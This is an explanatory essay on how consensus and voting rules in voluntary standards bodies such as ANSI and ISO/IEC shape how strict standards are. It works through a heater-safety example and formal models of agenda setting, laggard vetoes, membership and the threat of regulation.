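# How consensus rules shape the stringency of voluntary industry standards

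## Voluntary standards, consensus and what makes a standard strict

Voluntary industry standards are written requirements that firms follow without being legally required to. Suppose five companies that make portable electric heaters meet to agree on a safety standard. One wants a switch that cuts the power once the casing reaches 80 °C, three would settle for 90 °C, and the fifth will go no lower than 120 °C because it would have to redesign its cheapest model. The limit they publish, if any, depends partly on how they make decisions, and most industry bodies decide by some form of consensus.

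The fifth company is the laggard, the member that wants the least demanding standard, and the company that wants 80 °C is the leader. How much the laggard can get depends on the fallback, which is whatever applies if the talks fail. The fallback may be the present law, an older standard, or a rule that the government is expected to write. If it is no limit at all, the laggard loses little by refusing. If it is a government rule at 85 °C, refusing makes little sense. The laggard also has the option of exit, which means leaving the body, or never joining, and continuing to sell heaters that do not meet the standard. A laggard veto is the power of the least willing member, or a small group of such members, to block a stricter standard. The question is whether consensus rules give laggards this power.

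### Who writes voluntary standards, and why firms follow them

Coglianese writes in *Introduction to Voluntary Codes and Standards*, a teaching guide for law schools, that nongovernmental organisations produce voluntary standards, often in the same form as binding rules. Some are very specific. The National Fire Protection Association's fire code, for example, forbids open flames inside a crop maze. The United States had 41,500 active private standards in 1991, according to the National Research Council's *Standards, Conformity Assessment, and Trade* (1995). Professional societies, trade associations and membership organisations whose main business is standards each accounted for about a third. In finance and some other fields, standards often come from a self-regulatory body, which an industry runs or funds to set rules for its firms, with or without a government supervisor.

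Committees of volunteers draft the standards. According to *You Can Help*, a guide from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), engineers, designers and other industry representatives tend to do much of the work, alongside consumer advocates, testing laboratories, academics and officials. The mix varies with the type of organization. *Voluntary Standard Setting* (2015), an essay in *Ethics & International Affairs*, contrasts the large international networks, which try to include everyone a standard will affect, with consortia, small groups of companies that care less about balanced membership.

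The law does not require companies to follow a voluntary standard, but commercial pressure can. A large buyer may write a standard into its contracts, which the National Research Council observes makes it as mandatory for a supplier as a government's purchasing rule. An association may make compliance a condition of membership, and an insurer may refuse to cover a product that falls short. Courts may also use a standard to establish the duty of care a company owed to someone its product injured, so ignoring the standard becomes a legal risk even though no statute mentions it.

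Governments can also adopt a standard into law, usually by citing it in a regulation, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers wrote its first boiler code in 1914 because badly made boilers were exploding, and regulators in the United States and many other countries have since made large parts of it compulsory. Those parts then become part of the legal minimum and are no longer voluntary for the firms the law covers.

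The Office of Management and Budget's *OMB Circular A-119* (2016) directs US federal agencies to prefer voluntary consensus standards to government standards. An agency may still use its own standard where the consensus standard would serve its regulatory purpose less well. Similarly, the CPSC is required by statute to rely on a voluntary standard instead of a mandatory rule if the standard would eliminate or adequately reduce the risk and most of the industry is likely to comply. The heater makers may therefore face a mandatory rule if their voluntary standard is too weak.

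### What the rulebooks mean by consensus

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private body, accredits the organisations that develop American standards. In its *Essential Requirements*, ANSI (2025) defines consensus as substantial agreement among the directly interested parties, which means "more than a simple majority, but not necessarily unanimity". It sets no single threshold but gives an example of an acceptable rule, under which a majority of the voting group must cast a ballot, abstentions included, and at least two-thirds of those voting yes or no must approve. A developer may propose another method. ANSI (2026) confirmed in February that this text remains in effect unchanged.

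Under the example rule, a standard can pass with few votes. In a group of 30, 16 ballots are enough. If four of the 16 are abstentions, the standard passes with eight yes votes and four no votes, but fails if one of the eight switches sides.

ANSI is stricter about how a developer handles objections. The developer must try to resolve every objection that comes with relevant comments, and must tell the objector in writing what it decided and why. If the objector is still not satisfied, the developer must tell them they have a right to appeal and present the objection to the voters, who may then change their votes. The standard can still pass if the objection remains unresolved.

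According to the CPSC, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) defines consensus as general agreement, though not necessarily unanimity, where participants have considered comments and objections through fair, impartial, open and transparent processes. The definition doesn't specify a required share of votes. The 2016 text is still the version on the official list, OMB's *Circulars*.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), have the most detailed rules. The new edition of their joint *Directives* defines consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from "any important part of the concerned interests", reached by a process that tries to take every party's views into account, and adds that consensus need not imply unanimity (ISO/IEC, 2026). The edition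 takes effect on 5 October 2026 (ISO, 2026).

At the committee stage, the chair judges whether consensus exists. If there is doubt, a two-thirds vote of the participating members (countries that have committed to taking an active part) may settle it. The draft then goes to a formal ballot of national standards bodies, and sometimes to a second one. To pass each ballot, at least two-thirds of the votes of participating members must be in favour, and no more than one-quarter of all votes may be against.

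If the only voters are 20 participating members, a draft can pass with five noes but not with six. Fourteen yes votes would meet the two-thirds test, but six noes are 30 per cent of the total, which is over the one-quarter limit, so the draft needs three-quarters of the vote. When other countries vote as well, a draft can meet that limit and still fail the two-thirds test, which counts only participating members. If 12 participating members split seven to five, the draft fails even if 20 other countries all support it.

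A company has no vote at ISO and has to work through its national body. ISO and IEC encourage national bodies to abstain when they have no consensus at home, and they do not count abstentions. A laggard that divides its national committee without winning it over may therefore deprive the draft of one yes vote without adding a no vote. ISO and IEC also do not count negative votes submitted without technical comments.

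| Rule | Yes votes needed | No votes that block | How it differs from unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANSI, example rule | Two-thirds of yes and no votes, with a majority of the group voting | More than one-third | A minority can lose, but each objector gets a written answer and a right of appeal |
| Office of Management and Budget | No figure | No figure | General agreement is enough once participants have considered objections fairly |
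| ISO/IEC, formal ballots | Two-thirds of participating members' votes | More than one-quarter of all votes, or more than one-third of participating members' votes | A minority can lose, but the committee must answer all comments and try to resolve each no vote |
| Unanimity | No vote against | One | |

These are supermajority rules, or in OMB's case a looser standard, and the threshold determines whose consent a proposal needs and how many laggards it takes to block it. On safety standards, ANSI's customary test of balance allows no single interest, such as manufacturers, more than one-third of the seats. In a group of 30 that means ten manufacturers, who lose by 20 votes to ten if everyone votes. But if one of the other 20 abstains, the yes share falls to 19 out of 29, just under two-thirds, and the manufacturers block the standard. For other kinds of standard, the customary test only bars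 any interest from holding a majority, so manufacturers with 40 per cent of the seats could block a proposal without any help.

### Formal and practical vetoes

If four heater companies vote for a standard and one votes against it, 80 per cent are in favour. That is enough under ANSI's example rule, and it would be enough under the ISO tests if companies voted there as countries do. The fifth company has no formal veto. But if the chair will not call the vote until that company is content, it has a practical veto that does not appear in the rulebook.

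ISO/IEC rules address this danger. When a member declares sustained opposition, the committee's leaders first ask whether it comes from an important part of the interests concerned. If it does not, they record the opposition and continue. If it does, they must try in good faith to resolve it, but they have no obligation to succeed, and the opposition "is not akin to a right to veto". Much depends on the chair's temperament, because the leaders decide case by case which interests count as important.

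Objectors can also gain leverage through delay. After a committee draft has been circulated, any two participating members who disagree with the plan for the next step can force a discussion at a meeting. One round can take eight weeks for comments, four to compile them and twelve to issue a new draft, plus the wait for the meeting. Under the new edition, ISO cancels any project that has not reached approval within 36 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 months for an international standard. A laggard that likes the fallback can try to delay the project until it is cancelled. But the deadline may also speed up approval, since it gives a chair who wants a result a good reason to stop waiting and call the vote. There are no data on the new rule yet, so we can only guess which effect is larger.

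A chair who waits for consensus is not necessarily weak. ISO/IEC treat consensus as a condition for standards that firms will accept and use widely, with some justification. If the fifth company sells half the heaters in the market, outvoting it may produce a stricter text that covers half as many heaters, because the company can ignore the standard. The threat of exit can therefore work as a veto in practice, even under majority voting.

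### The four parts of stringency

Stringency is how much a standard demands, and it has four parts: what the standard covers, the level it sets, how binding its wording is, and how anyone checks compliance. A single revision can make a standard stricter in one of these respects and laxer in another.

In the first draft of the heater standard, every portable heater must cut out at 120 °C, manufacturers "shall" fit a second sensor as a back-up, and an independent laboratory tests each model. The published version lowers the cut-out temperature to 90 °C, which seems to favour the leader, but it covers only heaters above 1,000 watts, says manufacturers "should" fit the second sensor, and lets each company certify its own products. The level is now stricter, but the other three parts are weaker. If small heaters cause most of the fires, the published version could well prevent fewer fires than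 the draft would have.

ANSI treats a change from "shall" to "should" as substantive, so the developer must report it to the voters and open it to public comment again. ANSI also lets a standard require independent testing for health, safety or environmental reasons, provided that it does not dictate which laboratory does the work.

This gives a laggard room to bargain. A company that cannot stop the 90 °C limit may accept it in exchange for an exemption or self-certification, and a researcher who records only the temperature will conclude that the laggard lost. Stringency also depends on the legal minimum. A 90 °C limit adds nothing in a country whose law already requires 90 °C, even if it may look strict compared with other countries' standards.

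### The drafts that outsiders do not see

Suppose that the five companies publish a standard with a limit of 120 °C. The same text could have come about in at least three ways. The obvious explanation is that the laggard blocked a lower limit. Alternatively, all five might have agreed on 120 °C after tests showed that a 90 °C switch cuts out too often in ordinary use. Or the leader might never have proposed a lower limit because it expected to lose and did not want to spend a year finding out. Only in the first case did an actual objection under the decision rule produce the limit, though in the third the rule may still have influenced it without anybody casting a vote.

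Telling these cases apart requires the stricter drafts that the committee considered and dropped, which outsiders rarely have. ISO/IEC send committee drafts and the compiled comments to the committee's members. A stricter revision can also fail before anyone drafts it, because a proposal for new work must win two-thirds of the participating members who vote before it becomes a project. ANSI is more open, since it requires public notice of a proposed standard and of any substantive change to it. Outsiders can therefore learn what happened after the first public draft, but very little about what happened before. A developer may also abandon a proposal at its own discretion, without a vote.

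Weak standards from consensus bodies are poor evidence about the effect of consensus, because the members may have wanted weak standards anyway. Researchers learn more from evidence that shows the members' preferences separately from the result. In a laboratory, experimenters can assign preferences and change only the voting rule. Some bodies keep ballot records that include the rejected text and the names of those who voted against it. Researchers can also compare the standards of two bodies in the same industry that use different decision rules, but firms choose which body to join, and those that want an easy standard may have gathered in one of them.

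## Formal models of voting: which member decides how strict the standard is

A formal model can isolate the effect of a voting rule because the modeler sets what every member wants and changes only the rule, but it cannot show what any real committee did. Economists and political scientists built most of the relevant models for referendums, treaties and technical committees, so applying them to safety standards requires some justification.

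### The acceptance limit

Suppose a single number measures how strict a standard is. Each firm has a preferred level, p, and likes a standard less the further it is from p in either direction. A heater company may well prefer a stricter standard than the law requires, because fires in a rival's heaters make customers less willing to buy its own.

If the fallback, q, is below p, the firm ends up p − q short of what it wants when the talks fail, so it will tolerate a standard that is too strict by up to the same amount. Its acceptance limit, the strictest standard it would still take over the fallback, is therefore p + (p − q), or 2p − q. For example, a firm that wants 4 when the law is at 1 will vote for anything up to 7. (At exactly 7 it is indifferent and is usually assumed to vote yes.) If q is at or above p, the firm votes against anything stricter than q.

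Suppose seven firms prefer strictness levels of 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 9. The firm that prefers 9 is the leader and makes one proposal, which the others must accept or reject as it stands.

| Preferred level | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance limit, law at 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 15 | 17 |
| Acceptance limit, law at 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 14 |

With the law at 1 and a unanimity rule, the leader has to satisfy the firm that wants 2, so the strictest standard that can pass is 3. A two-thirds rule requires five of the seven votes, so the leader can ignore the two least willing firms and propose 7, the strictest standard the firm that wants 4 will accept. A simple majority requires four votes, so the leader only has to win over the firm that wants 5. That firm will accept up to 9, so the leader can pass the standard it prefers.

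The pivotal member is the one whose vote decides whether a proposal passes. This is the firm that wants 2 under unanimity, the firm that wants 4 if five votes are enough, and the firm that wants 5 under simple majority. Relaxing unanimity to allow a single no vote raises the result from 3 to 5.

The exact numbers depend on the assumption that firms dislike excess strictness and excess laxity equally. If each step above p hurts a firm twice as much as each step below it, the limit is p + (p − q)/2, and the three results fall to 2.5, 5.5 and 7, though the rules keep the same order.

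### What a stricter fallback does

If the firms now expect a new law at 4, the result under unanimity is 4, because the three firms that want 4 or less will not go beyond the law. The result is also 4 if five votes are needed, since only four firms want more. Under simple majority the leader can get 6, the strictest standard that the firm wanting 5 will now accept. The stricter law has raised the result under unanimity from 3 to 4, but lowered it from 7 to 4 when five votes are needed and from 9 to 6 under simple majority.

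The law sets a minimum that no firm can vote away. But a stricter law also gives firms that want more than it requires a better alternative to agreeing, so the leader can't push them as far past their preferred level. A firm that wants a standard of 5 will accept 9 if the alternative is 1, but not if the alternative is 4.

| Fallback | Unanimity | Six votes | Five votes | Four votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
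| 0 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Under unanimity, a stricter law can produce a weaker result. Raising the legal minimum from 1 to 2 lowers the result from 3 to 2, because the firm that wants 2 already has it and stops making concessions. Only a law above 3 improves on the original result, and at that point the voluntary standard adds nothing to the legal minimum.

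### Who makes the proposal

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, modeled local budget referendums as take-it-or-leave-it offers. An official who wants the largest possible budget, such as a school superintendent, proposes an amount. If voters reject it, spending falls back to a level set by law. They proved that while this fallback is below what the median voter wants, increasing it can reduce the budget that passes but never enlarge that budget. Once the fallback reaches the median voter's preferred level, no budget larger than the fallback can pass.

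They concluded that most voters may be better off if the official can levy some tax without asking them, though they admitted this looks perverse. Voters may gain because the official can then no longer threaten them with having no schools. In the same way, a weak law helps a leader that controls the agenda under majority rule.

The leader's advantage disappears if other firms can offer alternatives. Suppose any firm may propose an amendment and a simple majority decides each one. The firm that wants 5 proposes 5 against the leader's 9 and wins by five votes to two. No other proposal can then beat 5, because four firms prefer it to anything stricter and four prefer it to anything laxer. Majority rule with free amendment therefore leads to the median, 5, whether the law stands at 1 or at 4. Romer and Rosenthal credit this older result to the economists Bowen and Black, and point out that voters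 facing a single proposer cannot hold out until somebody offers the median.

A laggard can also control the agenda. If the firm that wants 2 makes the only proposal, it proposes 2. With the law at 1, all seven firms prefer 2 to no standard, so it passes under every voting rule. Under simple majority, the same seven firms can end up with 2, 5 or 9, depending on who may propose. That range is wider than the 3 to 9 that results from changing the voting rule when the leader proposes. Anyone who compares two standards bodies by their voting thresholds alone could easily mistake the effect of who wrote the drafts for an effect of the threshold.

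The single offer is a strong assumption. In *The Setter Model* (2012), Rosenthal himself wrote that it puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on the political process. He added that predicting a result requires knowing what the proposer and the voters want, what the rules allow, whether the voters look ahead, and what everyone knows. Outsiders rarely know all of this about a standards committee.

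A committee chair can usually propose more than once. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models a chair who makes a fixed number of proposals in a row, each against whatever the last vote left in place. In the paper's example, the chair prefers w to x, x to y and y to z, and z is in force. Majorities of the three voters prefer y to z, x to y and w to x, but all three voters prefer z to w. The chair proposes y, then x, then w, and every proposal passes even though the voters look ahead. They can see that passing y will lead to w, but rejecting it would lead to x, which a majority likes less than w.

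This works only if the chair can always find another proposal that both she and a majority prefer to the current one. When the dispute is about a single number, she may run out of such proposals. With the seven firms and the law at 4, the leader gets to 6 under simple majority, and extra rounds don't help it. But Ali and colleagues show that under simple majority the chair can almost always find such a proposal if the policy has three or more dimensions. A standard has at least four: coverage, level, wording and checks on compliance. If she can also offer payments or favours, she gets the outcome she wants under any rule that gives no single voter a veto.

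The chair is considerably weaker, however, if the number of rounds is unlimited. A deadline such as ISO's new 36-month limit on projects could therefore strengthen a chair who controls the drafts and weaken both leaders and laggards. This may not hold in practice, because the model also assumes that the chair knows what everyone wants and that only she can make proposals.

### The law of the least ambitious program

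The political scientist Arild Underdal gave the best-known statement of the laggard veto in 1980, writing about fisheries in the north-east Atlantic. His "law of the least ambitious program" applies when an arrangement needs the agreement of all significant parties and the parties consider it only on its own merits. Collective action then "will be limited to those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party" (quoted in Hovi and Sprinz 2006, *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*).

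For the seven firms with the law at 1, Underdal's ceiling is 3. The laggard would choose 2, but the result need not be that low. Where it falls below the ceiling depends on who proposes and the order of the votes. Suppose that the firms need unanimity and have two drafts, at 2 and 2.5, both of which every firm prefers to the law. If they vote on 2.5 first, the laggard blocks it, knowing that the others will then accept 2. If they vote on 2 first, the leader blocks it, knowing that the laggard will then accept 2.5. Hovi and Sprinz use a similar two-member example to show that unanimity can even produce the most ambitious of the available proposals.

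Underdal recognized exceptions to his law. Arguments, payments and political pressure can change a reluctant party's position, and in 1998 he added that only pivotal parties have a veto in practice. The United States, for example, rejected the Kyoto Protocol on climate change but could not stop it from entering into force. Similarly, an industry standard may not need a reluctant firm's agreement if the other firms are willing to go ahead without it.

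Hovi and Sprinz mainly object to Underdal's assumption that without an agreement every party goes its own way. That assumption fits a first treaty or a first standard, but when members revise an existing agreement, the old text usually stays in force until they replace it. Under unanimity, any member can then block a change in either direction. If the seven firms already have a standard at 3, the firm that wants 2 cannot get it lowered as long as it stays in the organisation. The convention on trade in endangered species works in a similar way, but it requires a two-thirds vote both to ban trade in a species and to lift the ban, so just over a third of the members can keep a ban that they could not have passed on their own. A consensus body may therefore be as slow to relax a standard as to tighten it.

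In the 1980s, European Community member states negotiated limits on pollution from large combustion plants under a unanimity rule. The United Kingdom resisted, but gave way after the other governments compensated its allies and left it isolated. A formal veto can therefore be weak when its holder is alone and has other business with the same partners. Talks on catalytic converters, also under unanimity, stalled over small cars because the group of reluctant countries was too large to isolate. They succeeded after the decision rule changed to majority voting, though Hovi and Sprinz note that other factors contributed.

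Members can also have more veto power in practice than the formal rules give them. Hovi and Sprinz reproduce figures from a database of international environmental agreements, in which 47 per cent of the formal decision rules call for unanimity or consensus, compared with 79 per cent of the rules actually used. Qualified majorities make up 22 per cent of the formal rules but 8 per cent of those in use. Governments that could outvote a laggard often prefer not to, and a model that uses the formal voting threshold will then identify the wrong pivotal member.

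### What a laggard can charge for its vote

In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and Tullock (1962) ask which voting rule a rational person would choose before knowing what the group would have to decide. The person weighs the harm the group's decisions may do to them against the time and effort needed to reach agreement. As more members have to agree, the harm falls, reaching zero at unanimity, while the time and effort increase and rise steeply near unanimity. The best rule minimizes the sum of the two, so it varies with the subject of the decision. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, they write that a rational person would always want unanimity if reaching agreement took no time or effort.

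Bargaining gets so difficult near unanimity because every member has a monopoly on its own consent, which the others need, and can try to demand the whole value of the agreement in return. Below unanimity, the others can turn to another member. In another chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, Buchanan and Tullock give the example of towns where 20 per cent of the neighbouring property owners can block an exception to the zoning rules. Even a stubborn owner there will usually accept a reasonable offer, for fear that too few others will join in blocking the exception.

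Suppose that each step away from its preferred level costs a firm $1 million. With the law at 1, the seven firms can agree unanimously on 3 without any payments. Moving the standard from 3 to 5 would gain $2 million for each of the firms that want 5, 6, 8 and 9, or $8 million in all, and would cost the firm that wants 2 $2 million. The four could compensate that firm and keep most of their gain. But because unanimity requires its vote, it may hold out for nearly all of the $8 million, and the firm that wants 3 may do the same. If six votes are enough, the other firms can pass 5 without the firm that wants 2, so they have no reason to pay for its vote.

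Buchanan and Tullock's theory is more favorable to unanimity than a safety regulator would be, because its rational person is a member of the group and can veto decisions that would harm them. People whose houses burn down because of a lax heater standard mostly have no vote on the committee, so the members' veto does not protect them.

Side payments can persuade the laggard to accept a stricter standard, but standards bodies do not encourage them. *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, a working paper (Farrell and Simcoe 2009), explains that consumers rarely take part in the negotiations and that companies that pay each other to agree may run into antitrust law. Payments would also tempt firms to submit weak proposals in the hope that a rival will pay them to drop them.

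A package deal avoids cash payments. The laggard accepts a stricter temperature limit in return for something it values in another standard or elsewhere in the same one, so the parties no longer judge the limit only on its merits. Farrell and Simcoe warn that such trades can fail if one side has to deliver later, since nothing forces it to keep its promise. A trade within a single standard is easier to enforce, but the exemptions or self-certification given in return may offset the stricter limit.

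A third option is differentiated duties. The standard could hold six firms to 5 and let the firm that wants 2 stay at 3, or give it several more years to comply. If firms care mainly about their own obligations, none has a reason to vote against this standard, and six firms would have to meet 5 instead of the 3 that all seven could otherwise have agreed on. The drawback is that the exemption goes to the firm that objected most, which may well have the most dangerous product.

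### Holding out for the better proposal

None of these models explains why consensus takes so long. *Choosing the rules for consensus standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2012) treats the process as a war of attrition. Two companies each want their own design to become the standard. They can't pay each other or compromise, and each knows the quality of its own proposal but not of the other's. The committee waits until one of them gives in.

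The company whose proposal is adopted gets W times that proposal's quality, and the company that gives in gets L times the same quality, with W larger than L. The quality of a company's own proposal therefore affects its payoff only if it wins, so a company with a better proposal gains more by holding out and waits longer. In the symmetric equilibrium, where both companies follow the same strategy, the one with the worse proposal always gives in first and the committee adopts the better proposal.

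The drawback is delay, which grows with vested interest. Farrell and Simcoe measure vested interest as v = (W − L)/L, where W is the value of winning and L the value of losing. If every quality between 0 and 1 is equally likely, their formulas imply that (1 − x²)^v of the agreement's original value remains by the time a company with quality x gives in. For a company with quality 0.5, waiting removes 25 per cent of that value if winning is worth twice as much as losing, and 44 per cent if it is worth three times as much.

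A neutral member can shorten the wait. This member doesn't know which proposal is better and can only decide when to break the deadlock, by voting for one of them at random. If the neutral member votes at once, the committee saves all the delay and learns nothing about quality. If the vote comes later, the worst proposals will probably have dropped out, and a random choice between two survivors does less damage. The same formulas give the average quality of the adopted standard, after a deduction for delay:

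| Winner's payoff | Wait until one side gives in | Random choice at once | Neutral member votes at the best time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the loser's | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Three times the loser's | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

A committee that could recognise the better proposal immediately would average 0.67. When vested interests are strong, waiting for consensus does worse than choosing a proposal at random on the first day. The tie-breaker does better than both, and companies have no reason to change how long they hold out before the tie-breaking vote, because the model's equilibrium already accounts for it. In practice, user representatives or academics could break the tie by casting the votes that complete a supermajority.

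In Farrell and Simcoe's model, the winner's patience comes entirely from the quality of its design. But they caution that a large company with a worse design may outlast a small one because it is less eager to have any standard at all. One company may also be so dominant that the others give in at once.

It is less certain that the model applies to safety levels. Farrell and Simcoe mention that consensus bodies also write safety standards, but they focus on compatibility, such as making one company's plug fit another's socket. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) explains that in compatibility disputes, companies can gain more by sharing either design than by each using its own. Both sides want an agreement, and delay hurts both. *Voting as a War of Attrition* (Kwiek, Marreiros and Vlassopoulos, 2019), which extends the idea to larger committees, states explicitly that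 its analysis does not apply if some members would be content to keep the status quo permanently.

Laggards on safety are often in that position. With the law at 1, the firm that wants 2 prefers the law to a standard of 5 and will never accept 5, however long the leader waits. A war of attrition can only take place over levels that both sides prefer to the law, such as 2 and 2.5. Even then, waiting need not favour the better standard. Getting 2 instead of 2.5 would double the laggard's gain over the law, from half a step to a full step, while getting 2.5 instead of 2 would increase the leader's gain by only half, from one step to one and a half. If both are equally impatient, the laggard has more reason to wait, regardless of how many fires either level would prevent. The argument that consensus is slow but reliably selects the better standard is therefore much weaker for safety levels than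 for plugs.

### Members who do not vote

Voting rules must specify whether a threshold is a share of the votes cast or a share of all members. Vermeule (2005), in *Absolute Voting Rules*, calls the second kind an absolute rule. Suppose that in a body of 100 members, 40 vote yes, 20 vote no and 40 abstain or stay away. The proposal has a two-thirds majority of the votes cast, but under an absolute rule it lacks even a simple majority, because abstaining or staying away has the same effect as voting no.

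If a standard needs yes votes from two-thirds of all members, five of the seven firms must support it. Suppose the law is at 1 and the firms that want 6 and 8 do not vote, perhaps because they have nobody to send. The leader then needs all five remaining firms, including the one that wants 2, so the two-thirds rule becomes unanimity among those voting and the leader can get no more than 3. If only votes cast count, four of the five are enough and the leader can get 5. With all seven voting, it would have got 7.

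An absolute rule also lets a firm oppose a safety standard without being seen to vote against it. The firm can stay away, claiming other business, and its absence hurts the proposal as much as a no vote. Vermeule argues that concealing opposition this way is sometimes useful, for example when it protects a member from pressure by a narrow interest group. It also makes ballot records harder to interpret, because a standard can fail with hardly any votes against it.

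## Formal models of membership: joining, leaving and the threat of law

A voting rule alone does not determine how strict a voluntary standard will be, because a firm that loses the vote can leave. If the leader of the seven firms in the voting models wins a standard of 7 with five votes, the two firms that want standards of 2 and 3 can resign and return to the legal minimum of 1. The standard then binds five firms, whereas the standard of 3 that unanimity allows would have bound all seven.

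Some of the firms that voted yes may leave too. A firm sets its acceptance limit by comparing a standard that everyone follows with a fallback that applies to everyone. But a firm thinking of leaving compares staying with being the only firm that meets just the legal minimum while its rivals comply. If the standard makes the public trust heaters in general, the firm that leaves keeps most of that benefit and saves the cost of complying. So a firm may sincerely vote for a standard and then do better by not following it. Members stay if they would lose something by leaving, such as a certification mark, cheaper insurance or a large customer that buys only from members.

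Departures also affect later votes. When all seven firms vote and can amend the proposal freely, the majority settles on 5. After the firms that want 2 and 3 leave, the median preference among the remaining five is 6, so the next revision may be stricter and may drive out the firm that wants 4.

### Breadth and depth

Breadth is how many firms a standard binds, and depth is how much it demands of each. Suppose ten heater companies of equal size belong to a standards body, and each step in strictness prevents ten fires a year among the heaters of every company that complies. Companies leave as the standard gets stricter:

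| Strictness | Members that stay | Fires prevented per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 10 | 200 |
| 3 | 9 | 270 |
| 4 | 8 | 320 |
| 5 | 6 | 300 |
| 6 | 4 | 240 |
| 7 | 2 | 140 |

Each step up to a standard of 4 prevents more fires overall. Beyond 4, the protection lost when companies leave outweighs the gain from those that stay. If each company votes for any standard it would stay for, unanimity produces a standard of 2, a two-thirds rule produces 4 and a simple majority produces 5. The two-thirds rule prevents the most fires here, but different numbers would favour a different rule. If the first company to leave sold ten times as many heaters as each of the others, a standard of 2 would prevent 380 fires, more than any stricter one, and unanimity would give the safest result by letting that company veto anything higher. The best standard is also laxer if customers switch to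 the cheaper heaters of the companies that left.

The table takes each company's willingness to stay as given, but free-riding can make it very low even when everybody would gain from a standard. Suppose an industry has ten identical companies, and each company's compliance costs it $3.5 million and brings $1 million to every company, itself included. If all ten comply, each gains $6.5 million. But a company that drops out saves $3.5 million and loses only $1 million, provided that the others continue. They will continue only if at least four members remain, because with fewer, each would spend more than it gains. A group of four is therefore stable, since one departure would end the standard and the $500,000 that each member gains from it. In a group of five, a member would gain more by leaving, because the other four would still comply.

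The economist Scott Barrett developed this argument about environmental treaties. He found that an agreement that no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join may have very few members, particularly when full cooperation would bring large gains. In later work he described "consensus treaties", which every country signs because they require little of each.

A body can also grow in stages. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998), which is also about agreements between states, explains why founders might admit members in order of their preferences. Suppose the firms that want 6, 8 and 9 start alone and agree on 6. The firms that want 4 and 5 prefer 6 to the law at 1, so they may join at 6 if membership is worth enough to stop them free-riding. The body would then have five firms at 6 instead of seven at 3, and under unanimity the later members could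 not weaken the standard.

Downs and colleagues use the history of the European Union and twenty environmental bodies to argue that this strategy greatly reduces the conflict between breadth and depth. However, many organisations did not grow this way. Gilligan (2004) points out that the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) admitted India, one of the most protectionist states, when it became independent, and gave former colonies of its members easy entry. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff*, a study of the GATT and its successor, the World Trade Organization, distinguishes the trade-off at an organisation's founding from one that may appear later, as a growing membership makes the organisation less effective. Under consensus, for example, firms that joined when the standard was at 6 can block a move to 7.

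These models only partly fit industry bodies because they were written for states, which have no government above them to impose a treaty. Firms usually have a government that can impose a rule.

### The threat of law

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) modelled an industry that reduces pollution voluntarily so that consumers will not lobby for a stricter law. Consumers lobby only if the law would benefit them more than the industry's voluntary standard does, by more than the cost of lobbying. Suppose a law would be worth $10 million to consumers and getting it passed would cost them $4 million. The industry can prevent lobbying by offering a standard worth $6 million to them, and has no reason to offer more. If better organisation cuts the cost of lobbying to $1 million, the industry has to offer $9 million. If lobbying costs more than $10 million, consumers will not lobby even if the industry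 offers nothing.

The literature review in *Allocating lawmaking powers* (Grajzl and Murrell, 2007) reports that firms in the model earn more than they would under the law, and that society may also gain because consumers spend less on lobbying. In the example, consumers end up with $6 million either way. But the example treats the industry as a single actor. With several firms, each would like the others to pay for preventing the law, and a laggard may refuse to contribute. Pre-emption may also require broad participation, as it does under the CPSC's test of likely compliance.

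The threat can also affect how strictly a body checks compliance. *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) models a self-regulatory body whose members, such as stockbrokers, might cheat their customers. A broker invests a client's money and reports the result. The client cannot see the true result, so the broker can understate it and keep the difference. The risk of investigation and a fine can keep brokers honest, and so can paying them a large share of any good result they report. The body wants its members to earn as much as possible, so it investigates rarely. Clients then have to pay the large share, even though brokers compete for their business.

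The body investigates more often if the government can investigate too. The government acts after seeing how often the body investigates. It cares about clients, but its investigations cost more than the body's. Clients bear these costs, and some take their money elsewhere, which hurts the brokers. The body therefore investigates just often enough to keep the government out.

Van Koten and Ortmann (2014), in *Self-Regulatory Organizations Under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight*, put numbers on the model for a laboratory test. In their baseline version, a government investigation costs four times as much as one by the self-regulatory body, and each side chooses among three levels. Without a government the body would investigate 32 per cent of suspicious reports, for a payoff of 17. With a government, its choices look like this:

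| Body investigates | Government's best response | Body's payoff | Government's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 67% | 8 | 6 |
| 32% | A further 32% | 10 | 9 |
| 67% | Nothing | 11 | 13 |

When investments succeed a quarter of the time, the body does best by investigating 67 per cent of reports itself, which keeps the government out. When they succeed half the time, it does better by investigating 37 per cent and letting the government add another 37 per cent. Van Koten and Ortmann found that people playing the two roles behaved broadly as the theory predicts. But the players could see the payoffs, so the experiment is weak evidence of whether a real body would believe that its government was ready to act.

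The threat of government enforcement works only if the government, left to itself, would investigate more than the self-regulatory body would. A rival body can also weaken enforcement. *Competition among Exchanges and Enforcement Policy* models two profit-making exchanges that police their own brokers and compete for trading. If investors cannot tell how efficiently each exchange monitors, competition leads to less enforcement and lower total welfare than a single exchange would provide. In their follow-up, *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation*, DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2007) found that a self-regulator's investigations can even harm customers by displacing the reputational penalty that cheats would otherwise face.

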